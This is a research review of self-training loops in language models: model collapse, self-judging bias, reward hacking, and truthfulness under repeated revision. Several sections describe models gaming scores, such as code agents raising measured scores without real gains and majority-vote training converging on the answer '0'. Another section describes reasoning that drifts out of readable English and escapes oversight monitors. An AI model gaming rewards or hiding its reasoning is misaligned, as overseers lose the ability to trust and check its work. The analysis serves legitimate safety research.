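In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of every 64-token passage, and those continuations became the next generation's training set. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34, but training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points in later generations. The increase was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data. Without original data, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about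 medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably sped this up. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it drops unusual phrasing that random sampling might have kept.

### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues' proofs assume that each model trains only on the previous model's output. (*Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) corrects the notation for this assumption.) *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. The researchers trained small language models from scratch in every generation, using a collection of simple children's stories as the original data. The table shows the models' error in predicting held-out text, where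 lower is better.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, data accumulated | Generation 4, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama-2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama-2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama-2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Accumulation also produces a larger dataset, which could explain the difference. To test this, the researchers replaced the data with an equally large set of purely generated stories, and the GPT-2 model's error still rose to 2.18. When they made sampling favour the most probable words, the error under replacement reached 5.82, which fits the suspicion about beam search.

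They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and outputs. With $d$ inputs, $T$ new examples per generation and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the test error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=c\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<1.65\,c,\qquad c=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

When data accumulates, generation $i$'s data makes up only $1/i$ of the pool, so its noise moves the fitted line $1/i$ as much as it would if that data were used alone, and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. After 100 generations, the error is $100c$ if each generation's data replaces the last and $1.63c$ if the data accumulates, where $c$ is the error added by the first generation's noise.

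The proof assumes a linear model with more examples than input variables, constant noise and batches of equal size. Language models meet none of these conditions exactly. The language experiments are more relevant, but their results for accumulation cover only a few generations, and average error is a poor measure of whether rare content survives. In an experiment with images of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the damage but didn't stop it, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

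How much outside data does a loop need? An earlier version of Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim's *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) claimed that collapse follows when the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. The current version withdraws this claim as too strong. It describes each new model $Q_{t+1}$ as a mixture of a fixed outside source $P$ and the previous model $Q_t$:

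$$Q_{t+1}=\alpha_t P+(1-\alpha_t)Q_t.$$

Each round removes a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the remaining difference from $P$. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the difference shrinks to zero even though the shares do too. A tenth of it remains after nine rounds and a hundredth after 99. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the difference only shrinks toward half its original size. The shares must add up to infinity for the difference to shrink to zero. The number of samples must also grow fast enough to keep chance errors small compared with the correction.

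Zenil and colleagues also calculate how quickly chance alone reduces variety. If variety is measured as the probability that two random outputs differ, a round of resampling with $N$ outputs reduces it by a fraction of $1/N$ on average. With 1,000 outputs, ten rounds remove only about 1% of the variety, although rare outputs disappear much sooner. The other kinds of error must therefore cause much of the rapid decline in the language experiments.

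This mixture model has no selection step, which limits what it can predict about self-improvement. Zenil and colleagues accept that a proof checker or a program test can supply outside correction even when a model wrote nearly all the training text. In their Gemma-2 experiments, Costello and colleagues replaced the training data every round but selected it with an answer key, and that outside correction may be why pass@20 did not fall overall.

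### A remedy for shrinking variety

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, tried to preserve variety in a loop with an answer key. Their method keeps the answers from all earlier rounds, removes outliers that may be of poor quality, and then builds training pairs from answers that differ as much as possible. They ran it on Mistral-7B for up to six rounds and compared it with ordinary DPO. These are the results at each method's best round, with 50 new answers per training problem:

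| Measure | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording, right answers | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| pass@1 | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| pass@50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

DIVE made the wording more varied, by 45% on GSM8K and 13% on MATH, while pass@1 held steady. But with 50 attempts per problem (pass@50), the model solved no more problems on GSM8K and slightly fewer on MATH. With ten new answers per problem, DIVE raised pass@50 on MATH from 58.0% to 61.0%, but keeping the earlier answers without choosing them for variety gave the same 61.0%. These results offer no sign that more varied wording helps the model solve more problems, though they come without margins of error, so differences of two or three points could be noise.

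The ordinary loop supports the same conclusion. Variety fell round after round, but pass@50 stayed stable. Right answers lost 43.8% of their variety on the easiest problems, where variety matters least, and 19.7% on the hardest. So the loss of variety that Wu and colleagues found need not mean that a model can solve fewer problems. A faulty judge is the clearer danger to breadth, since Song and colleagues saw pass@k fall at large k when a model chose the training answers, but not when they were chosen using an answer key.

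### Reasoning that other models can't follow

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually scores only the final answer, so the reward gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

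Here $x$ is a prompt, $\pi$ is the model, and both distributions cover the reasoning and the answer together. Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples puts an upper limit on this drift, but training on final-answer rewards does not. Their result does not predict how far a model will actually drift.

The researchers used small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights each. They trained each model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and, separately, by fine-tuning on the benchmark's written solutions, using five random seeds per method. They then cut the reasoning off at ten different points and had other models guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the question. The guessing models were either three outside models or sibling runs, which shared the starting model, data and training method but used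 a different seed. Negative numbers in the table mean that reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from fine-tuning.

| Readers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Sibling runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

Comparing models with similar accuracy gave the same pattern. Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to Qwen's existing skill at these problems. The base Qwen model often gave a right answer and then carried on inventing new questions, so about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama rose from 2% to 23% and had to learn something closer to a new skill. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies new abilities. But they used one dataset and only one model that already knew the task, so something else about Qwen could explain the exception. The comparison with fine-tuned models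 also doesn't show how readability changed from the starting model or from round to round.

In these experiments, siblings of the Llama and Gemma models had more trouble following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. This matters for oversight because developers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it plans to cheat or exceed its permissions, and can use other models to help when there is too much to read. Even a model with the same origin and training may not be an ideal reader.

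Preventing drift may reduce performance. Sullivan and Koller point out that a penalty for mixing languages made DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, easier to read but worse at its tasks. They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. This theorem is only limited evidence that readability reduces performance, because their definition of drift includes the answer. Suppose people give a certain wrong answer 1% of the time. As the model's chance of giving it approaches zero, the measured drift grows without limit, even if the model explains every step in plain English. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem experimentally, so it is unclear how much performance a developer would lose by keeping a model's reasoning readable.

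## What happens when the model judges its own work?

A model that scores its own answers may judge most of them sensibly and still favour unwanted traits, such as extra length or a confident tone. The effect is small in one round but can become large over many, because each new model learns from answers the judge selected, and the judge then applies the same preference again.

### How a small bias compounds

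Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this kind of loop. The model writes $K$ candidates and a judge picks one, with the chance of picking candidate $x$ proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is its score. The next model then reproduces the distribution of picked answers exactly. When $K$ is very large, the candidates mirror the model's overall output, so

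$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\sum_y p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}},$$

where $p_t(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ after $t$ rounds. The sum is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect how common one answer is relative to another. Each round multiplies by another factor of $e^{r(x)}$, which gives

$$p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain padding, and the judge scores these 0.3 higher than equally good plain answers. The odds of a padded answer start at 1 to 4, and each round multiplies them by $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35. After five rounds the odds are 4.5 times their starting value, so 53% of answers are padded. After ten rounds the odds are 20 times their starting value, and 83% of answers are padded.

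| Share of padded answers | Start | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks from very many candidates | 20% | 53% | 83% | 99% |
| Judge picks from two candidates | 20% | 34% | 52% | 83% |
| Very many candidates, half the training data from outside | 20% | 26% | 26% | 26% |

Choosing from only two candidates slows the process but doesn't stop it. In all three rows, we assume that the judge never changes and that training copies the selected answers perfectly. In the first two, we also assume that no outside data enters the loop. Real loops may select answers differently. Yuan and colleagues used pairs of best and worst answers, so these percentages don't predict what happened in their experiment.

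Ferbach's group also relates the number of rounds to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training models on human preferences. RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. With very many candidates, $t$ rounds of selection produce the same model as RLHF with $\beta=1/t$. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to one RLHF run with $\beta=0.1$, a tenth of the value for a single round. A developer who only checks that each model stays close to the previous one can miss a large total change.

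The expected value of $e^{r(x)}$ rises until only the highest-scoring answers remain, which is good if the score matches what people want. But a score can also favour something its designers never considered. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500, favouring those that a separate classifier labelled with high confidence. The proportions of the ten classes became more and more uneven even though the score didn't explicitly favour any class, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

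### Outside data and a judge that changes

In the bottom row of the table, half of each round's training data comes from an outside source in which 20% of answers are padded. The judge's bias keeps the padded share above 20%, but the outside data makes it settle at about 26%. Ferbach and colleagues saw something similar with images. When two thirds of the training data was real, the class proportions stayed roughly even while the average score rose and then levelled off.

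Their proof that the model stays close to the outside data covers only loops where selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of candidates the judge picks from. With four candidates, that means less than a quarter. Larger shares might also be safe. A small amount of real data may not be enough if someone manipulates the selection. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), it failed to protect a CIFAR-10 image generator from attackers who distorted the choices.

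When a model judges its own work, updating the model also updates the judge, which breaks the assumption of a fixed judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case in which human users choose among a model's outputs and gradually come to prefer whatever the model tends to produce. Without outside data, the model can converge on any single output and produce nothing else, while the users' preferences shift to match it.

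The paper describes this as an initial advantage that locks in, but its proof requires the advantage to be large. More than half of the model's outputs must already be of the winning kind, and the users' preferences must already be close to it. If every round includes enough outside data, the loop reaches the same stable mixture wherever it starts. The equations use people as judges, not a language model grading itself, but they show how a judge whose preferences shift towards the model's output could reinforce early preferences.

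### Self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on its own ratings. They told it to give each response up to five points, based on relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

| Measure | Seed examples only | One self-judged round | Two self-judged rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
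| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. It doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long. Language models used as judges often favour longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues say this may have contributed to the result. They also compared the models with a fine-tuned baseline on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer, and the later models won more often. This is evidence of some real improvement, though human readers may also favour longer answers. Accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to training prompts that had little to do with those subjects.

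The second row shows how often the model ordered two answers the same way as human raters. This agreement rose even though the self-judged rounds contained no new examples of judging. But people wrote the answers in this test, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at judging its own increasingly long answers. The wording of the scoring instructions affected agreement far more than the extra rounds. With a different five-point prompt, the baseline model's agreement dropped from 65.1% to 26.6%.

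Yuan and colleagues suggest that safety might also improve, since a better judge could catch problems that earlier versions missed, but they did not test this. Their scoring instructions give little reason to expect this improvement, because no point depends on whether an answer is harmful. A refusal might even score badly, since most of the points go to answers that address the user's request.

### Training the judge as well

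If a model's answers improve but its judging doesn't, it may stop finding useful differences between the answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to prevent this by having one model play three roles. As the actor, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each prompt. As the judge, it scores each answer eleven times, and the average is the reward. As the meta-judge, it takes the answer whose scores varied most, compares pairs of its own written judgements of that answer, and decides which judgement in each pair better follows the scoring instructions. DPO then trains the model on the preferred answers and preferred judgements together.

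The method also controls length by using the shortest of the answers that score near the top as the preferred answer in a training pair, and the longest of those that score near the bottom as the rejected one. The researchers added the same control to ordinary self-rewarding training to compare the two. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo and are statistically adjusted for differences in length.

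| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-rewarding | Average length, meta-rewarding (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 1,943 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 2,003 |

The starting model here had already received some training as a judge. Before that training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9%. Most of the gains from self-rewarding training remain after controlling for length. Meta-rewarding did better, but most of its lead appeared in the fourth round, after the researchers had stopped training the judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

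The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. On 170 pairs of answers, the meta-rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time after the fourth round, compared with 53.0% for self-rewarding and an expected 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, chance could easily explain the difference. When each model chose its own best and worst answers for GPT-4 to compare, the two models' agreement rates were almost the same, at 64.5% and 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last in later rounds.

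Training the judge also introduced new biases. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the more generous one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round. To measure the effect on scoring, the researchers gave successive judges answers written by the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, so a developer who saw only the scores might wrongly think that the answers had improved. As scores approach the maximum, the judge also has less room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

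Whether stronger length control appears to help depends on the measure of success. In the fourth round of self-rewarding training, a stronger setting shortened answers from 2,063 characters to 1,806. The ordinary win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, but the length-adjusted rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%.

### Rising scores without better work

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. It can happen even when the model's weights don't change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model both wrote essays and evaluated them, using a different prompt for each role. The writer repeatedly revised each essay in response to the evaluator's score and feedback. Human raters graded the essays using the same criteria. Over successive revisions, the model's scores rose without a matching rise in the human ratings.

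Repeated revision alone can produce essays that the evaluator overrates. The model had access to the feedback on its earlier drafts, so it could respond directly to the evaluator's preferences in each revision.

An outside score, such as one based on running code rather than on a model's opinion, can also fail if it doesn't measure what the developer wants. An earlier study included as an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) tested agents that repeatedly rewrite code, using the results of running each version to guide the next. The measured score improved without a gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up graphics-processor programs from KernelBench and 46.8% of attempts on the algorithm problems in ALE-Bench.

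### Voting towards the same wrong answer

A majority vote can also replace the written score. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses one in a reinforcement learning loop called Self-Rewarded Training, which rewards each answer that matches the most common one. This should help as long as the majority answer is more accurate than a single attempt. Accuracy rose at first but collapsed with continued training.

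*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It proves, for a single question in an idealised setting, that rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If the right answer starts out as the most common one on 60% of questions, this predicts that accuracy will settle at about 60%, so it doesn't explain why accuracy would fall almost to zero.

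*Co-rewarding* (2025) found that majority-vote training, which rewards the answer a model gives most often, briefly improved performance and then reduced it to near zero. The model had learned to give "0" as its final answer, even after correct reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science questions. In one problem, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered "0". All its other attempts at the problem also answered "0", so it received full reward.

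Training on one question also changes how the model answers others. A model that answers "0" to every question agrees with itself perfectly without solving any of them. Once this habit spreads, the majority vote can't correct it because the majority answer is now "0" too. Grading against an answer key would give those answers no reward.

*Co-rewarding* makes this shortcut harder to learn by pairing each question with a reworded version. The majority answer to each version serves as the target for the other, so the model has to answer consistently across wordings. This worked better than majority voting on the original questions, the reworded questions or both sets combined. The method doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a model that answered "0" to both versions would still get full reward.

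These experiments used small open models, and the 2026 result comes from one training run. They show that the collapse can happen, but not how often it would happen in larger models or after fewer updates.

### When the owner and the public both choose

Both the company that trains a model and the people who use it select among its outputs. Users share some outputs and ignore others, and the ones they share may end up in later training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models this as a repeated process. The company selects outputs and trains the next model on them. Users then select from the new model's outputs, and their choices go into the dataset. Each side chooses outputs in proportion to the exponential of its own scores, as in the padding example, and neither side's preferences change.

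The long-run outcome depends on which outputs each side scores highest:

- If their favourites are the same, only those outputs survive. The rest disappear exponentially fast.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the outputs in the overlap survive.
- If their favourites don't overlap, only the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preferences decide which of those remain.

So a more agreeable pair of judges doesn't protect variety. If both sides share a single favourite, the model eventually produces nothing else.

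Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for cases where the two sets of favourites differ. No process of this kind can have all three of these properties:

1. Coverage: some outputs that only the owner ranks highest survive, and so do some that only the public ranks highest.
2. Equal influence: swapping the two sides' preferences leaves the outcome unchanged.
3. Independence from the start: two starting models that can each produce every possible output lead to the same outcome.

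The owner's dominance in the third case depends on a simplification in the stated equations, which make each new model match the owner's selection exactly, so the public's selection has no direct effect on it. If the next model instead learned from outputs that had passed through both selections, each with very many candidates, the two exponentials would multiply. The two sides' scores would then add together, and the order of selection wouldn't matter.

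For example, the owner might score three kinds of answer 1, 0.8 and 0, while the public scores them 0, 0.8 and 1. According to the theorem, the owner's favourite survives. Under the alternative, the two sets of scores add up to 1, 1.6 and 1, so the middle answer wins even though it is neither side's favourite. Coverage would still fail, as the impossibility theorem requires, but the owner would have no special power.

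The language-model experiment doesn't settle which account is better. Falahati and colleagues trained GPT-2 on short sentences, with the owner and the public each preferring a certain range of lengths. When the preferences conflicted, the outputs settled at around four words. The public's range was five to six words, but the paper gives the owner's range as one to three in one place and three to four in another. If the owner wanted three to four, the result would support the theorem, because four is the length in that range closest to the public's. If the owner wanted one to three, four words is a compromise outside both ranges.

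### Can developers remove the bias?

One remedy, *CREAM* (2024), compares how the current model and an earlier version rank the same answers, and weakens the training signal when the rankings differ, on the assumption that an unstable preference is more likely to be noise. The paper tests the method on Llama-3 over two self-judged rounds. The plain version scored answers by comparing their probabilities under two versions of the model, while the prompted version asked the model for a score, as Yuan and colleagues did.

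| Benchmark | Start | Plain, after two rounds | CREAM, after two rounds | Prompted, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4% | 77.5% | 81.7% | 79.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 86.8% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.1% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 80.2% |
| SIQA | 69.5% | 70.4% | 72.1% | 66.6% |

CREAM improved all five scores by about 3 to 4 points. Prompted scoring reduced four of them by about 3 to 6 points, which suggests that the Llama 2 70B results don't hold for every model and setup. But comparing the rankings of two model versions can't detect a bias that both share. If both score padded answers 0.3 too high, their rankings agree and padding keeps increasing.

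Developers can target a known bias directly, as meta-rewarding does with length control, but training may then exploit a different bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a separate reward model and a penalty for each token. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
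|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU didn't change, so a developer who tested only that benchmark would have missed the decline. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The penalty probably had this effect because expressions of doubt lengthen answers and reward models tend to score them poorly, so removing them raises the reward.

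This was a single stage of training with a fixed outside judge, so it doesn't show how the problem would develop over rounds of self-judging. Lamparth and colleagues point out that repeated corrections could pass a new bias from one round to the next. In their theory, developers might not notice the problem because they usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, while training pushes the model towards answers that may be rare in that set. The paper constructs four starting models for which the fixed test gives identical results, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. After training, one model improves cleanly, another improves but picks up a new bias, a third swaps one bias for another without improving, and a fourth gets worse because the correction goes too far.

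Measuring the correlation between length and reward across all prompts together can be misleading, because training compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth's group applied an existing correction for length bias to five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

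Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found related problems in reward models. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data meant to reduce that preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. The team reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing the matching directions from the models' internal representations. This simple method didn't work well for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) or for a preference for particular models' writing styles. The style preference could matter when a model judges its own work, if the model also favours its own style.

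Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a model's answers after training on the corrected reward, and tracking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 papers on bias correction that they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had worked without creating another bias. Their test covers only the features that developers choose to measure. It also needs a separate measure of quality, so developers can't use it in a loop that runs entirely on the model's own scores.

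## Does factual accuracy keep pace with fluency?

A judge can tell from an answer alone whether it is fluent, meaning grammatical, well organised and easy to read. To tell whether it is true, the judge has to know the facts or look them up, because a made-up birth date reads just like a real one. A loop that selects answers by how good they look can therefore make a model more polished and confident without making it more accurate. Yuan and colleagues' scoring instructions, for instance, had no separate point for truth. Song and colleagues' trivia results showed that self-judging adds very little when the task is to recall facts.

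Longer answers can also contain more false claims, even when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose a model writes biographies containing 20 claims, of which 15 are true. If it learns to write 40 claims and 75% are still true, the number of false ones doubles from 5 to 10. If only half of the extra claims are true, the share of true claims falls to 62.5%. An increase in the number of false claims is therefore a different finding from a drop in the share of true ones, and a study can report either or both.

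### Twenty cycles of revision

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tracked truthfulness and capability over up to 20 cycles of self-improvement. Qwen3-8B attempted 63 tasks from each of three benchmarks: HumanEval (short Python programs), GSM8K, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In each cycle, the system scored the model's answer, checked it against a list of rules, and put the results into a prompt asking for a better answer. The cycles stopped early if quality levelled off or a warning measure crossed its threshold.

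One of those warning measures is the Goal Drift Index, which compares the current answer with the first one:

$$\text{GDI}=0.38\,\Delta_{\text{semantic}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{lexical}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structural}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distributional}}$$

The semantic part is the distance between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The lexical part compares word frequencies, and the structural part compares features such as length, line count and the use of lists. The distributional part measures how far the model's recent answers have moved as a group. The researchers chose the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 using a small set of answers that people had labelled as drifting or not.

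The paper's appendix also defines a Capability Alignment Ratio, the gain in quality per unit of drift. If $Q_c$ is the quality after cycle $c$ and $Q_0$ is the quality of the first answer, then

$$\text{CAR}_c=\frac{Q_c-Q_0}{\text{GDI}_c}.$$

| Measure | Code | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at the start | 0.672 | 0.689 | 0.678 |
| Quality at the end | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.704 |
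| Relative gain | 18.3% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| Average Goal Drift Index | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| Rule violations | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| Capability Alignment Ratio, as reported | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.599 |
| Average gain divided by average drift | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

All 170 rule violations came from the truthfulness questions. Fabrication accounted for 91 of them and overconfidence for 48. The paper reports that truthfulness answers obeyed 98.7% of the rules on average, but there was still roughly one violation for every seven answers, given that 63 questions with at most 20 cycles each produce about 1,260 answers.

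Sahoo and colleagues suggest that truthfulness may improve less because greater fluency raises the risk of made-up claims. They did not measure fluency, so this is a conjecture. A simpler explanation, which the experiment also doesn't test, is that a programming or mathematics problem usually contains the information needed to fix a mistake, while reconsidering a factual question can't supply a missing fact.

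A more basic problem with the drift measure is that none of its four parts measures truth. If the model's first answer is one wrong sentence and its second is a correct paragraph, the parts might come to 0.15, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.25. The index would then be 0.34, about the average in this experiment, even though all of the change was an improvement. Adding the word "not" to a long, accurate answer could make it false while barely changing the index.

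This also makes the Capability Alignment Ratio hard to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues report that the ratio started near 1, fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, and then levelled off. They conclude that early gains come with little loss of alignment and later ones with more. But if drift includes harmless rewording and corrections, a falling ratio may only mean that the gains got smaller while the answers kept changing.

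The reported ratios also don't follow from the definition. With an average drift of 0.354 on truthfulness, a ratio near 0.6 would need a gain of about 0.2, but the gain was 0.026. Averaging the ratios task by task can't explain a difference that large. In the last row of the table, calculated from the reported averages, truthfulness is even further behind. This is because its gain was small, as its drift was only slightly higher than for code and mathematics.

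Other figures contradict each other too:

- The text says that 27.5% of tasks converged and gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%. Later it reports 91.5%, while a figure caption says that 72.5% did not converge.
- The number 170 appears as the count of rule violations, as the count of times quality fell back from an earlier peak, and as the count of tasks where this never happened.
- One task supposedly had 117 of those falls in quality, although no task could run for more than 20 cycles.
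- The paper lists pass-or-fail measures of quality for code and mathematics. Pass-or-fail marks averaging 0.67 would have a standard deviation of about 0.47, but the reported value for code is 0.16. The scores must therefore be graded in some way or averaged over several attempts.

Even if all the figures were right, the experiment would be weak evidence about self-training. The appendix presents each cycle as a new model, but only the prompt changes and the weights stay the same. The system also scores each answer against a reference answer and uses that assessment to write the next prompt, so the loop has an external check that many real loops lack. The researchers expect that the loop would drift more without their safeguards, but they didn't test this, so the results can't show how much the safeguards helped. At most, the study is evidence that revision with outside feedback improved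 code and mathematics much more than truthfulness, which rose slightly.

### Asking the model to think again

Revision can go much worse when the feedback contains no information. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, gave GPT-3.5 the 817 TruthfulQA questions in multiple-choice form and then asked "Are you sure?" for ten iterations. Accuracy dropped from about 70% to about 45% the first time they asked and stayed there. Roughly a third of all answers changed from right to wrong, and about an eighth from wrong to right. In one example, the model correctly said that Canada is independent of the United Kingdom, then apologised and chose an option saying it is part of the United Kingdom.

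The wording of the follow-up seems to have caused most of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy rose over the iterations from 69.1% to 74.2% when the researchers repeated the question, and from 68.7% to 73.7% when they asked the model to list relevant facts and then answer again. Krishna and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's apologies, because it apologised every time they asked whether it was sure. But it apologised in 44% of cases when they repeated the question and never when they asked for facts, and accuracy improved by about the same amount with both prompts. So the apology may matter less than the hint that the answer was wrong.

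GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may be less likely to change a right answer when prompted. The result still matters for retraining, because a developer might train on revised answers. Here, the same model would have produced training data that was 45% correct with one prompt and 74% correct with another.

Confidence can also separate from accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

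$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_k|$ is the number in bin $k$, and $\text{acc}(B_k)$ and $\text{conf}(B_k)$ are the accuracy and average confidence of the answers in that bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points on the first 60 answers and perfectly calibrated on the other 40, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, asking "Are you sure?" raised the error from 0.17 to 0.30.

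Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tracked calibration over several rounds in which a model criticised and then revised its own answer. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, on the MMLU exam questions. They report that calibration error rose over the rounds, and that high-confidence answers were less often right in the fifth round than in the first. For the DeepSeek model, this happened even though its accuracy improved over the rounds when it wrote out long reasoning, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

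But these errors are suspiciously large. The paper reports that Llama-2's error stayed below 0.7 and that the DeepSeek model's was higher than Llama-2's. An overconfident model with an error of 0.7 can be right at most 30% of the time, and guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives 25%. So either the models were doing little better than guessing by that point, or the extracted probabilities were a poor measure of confidence.

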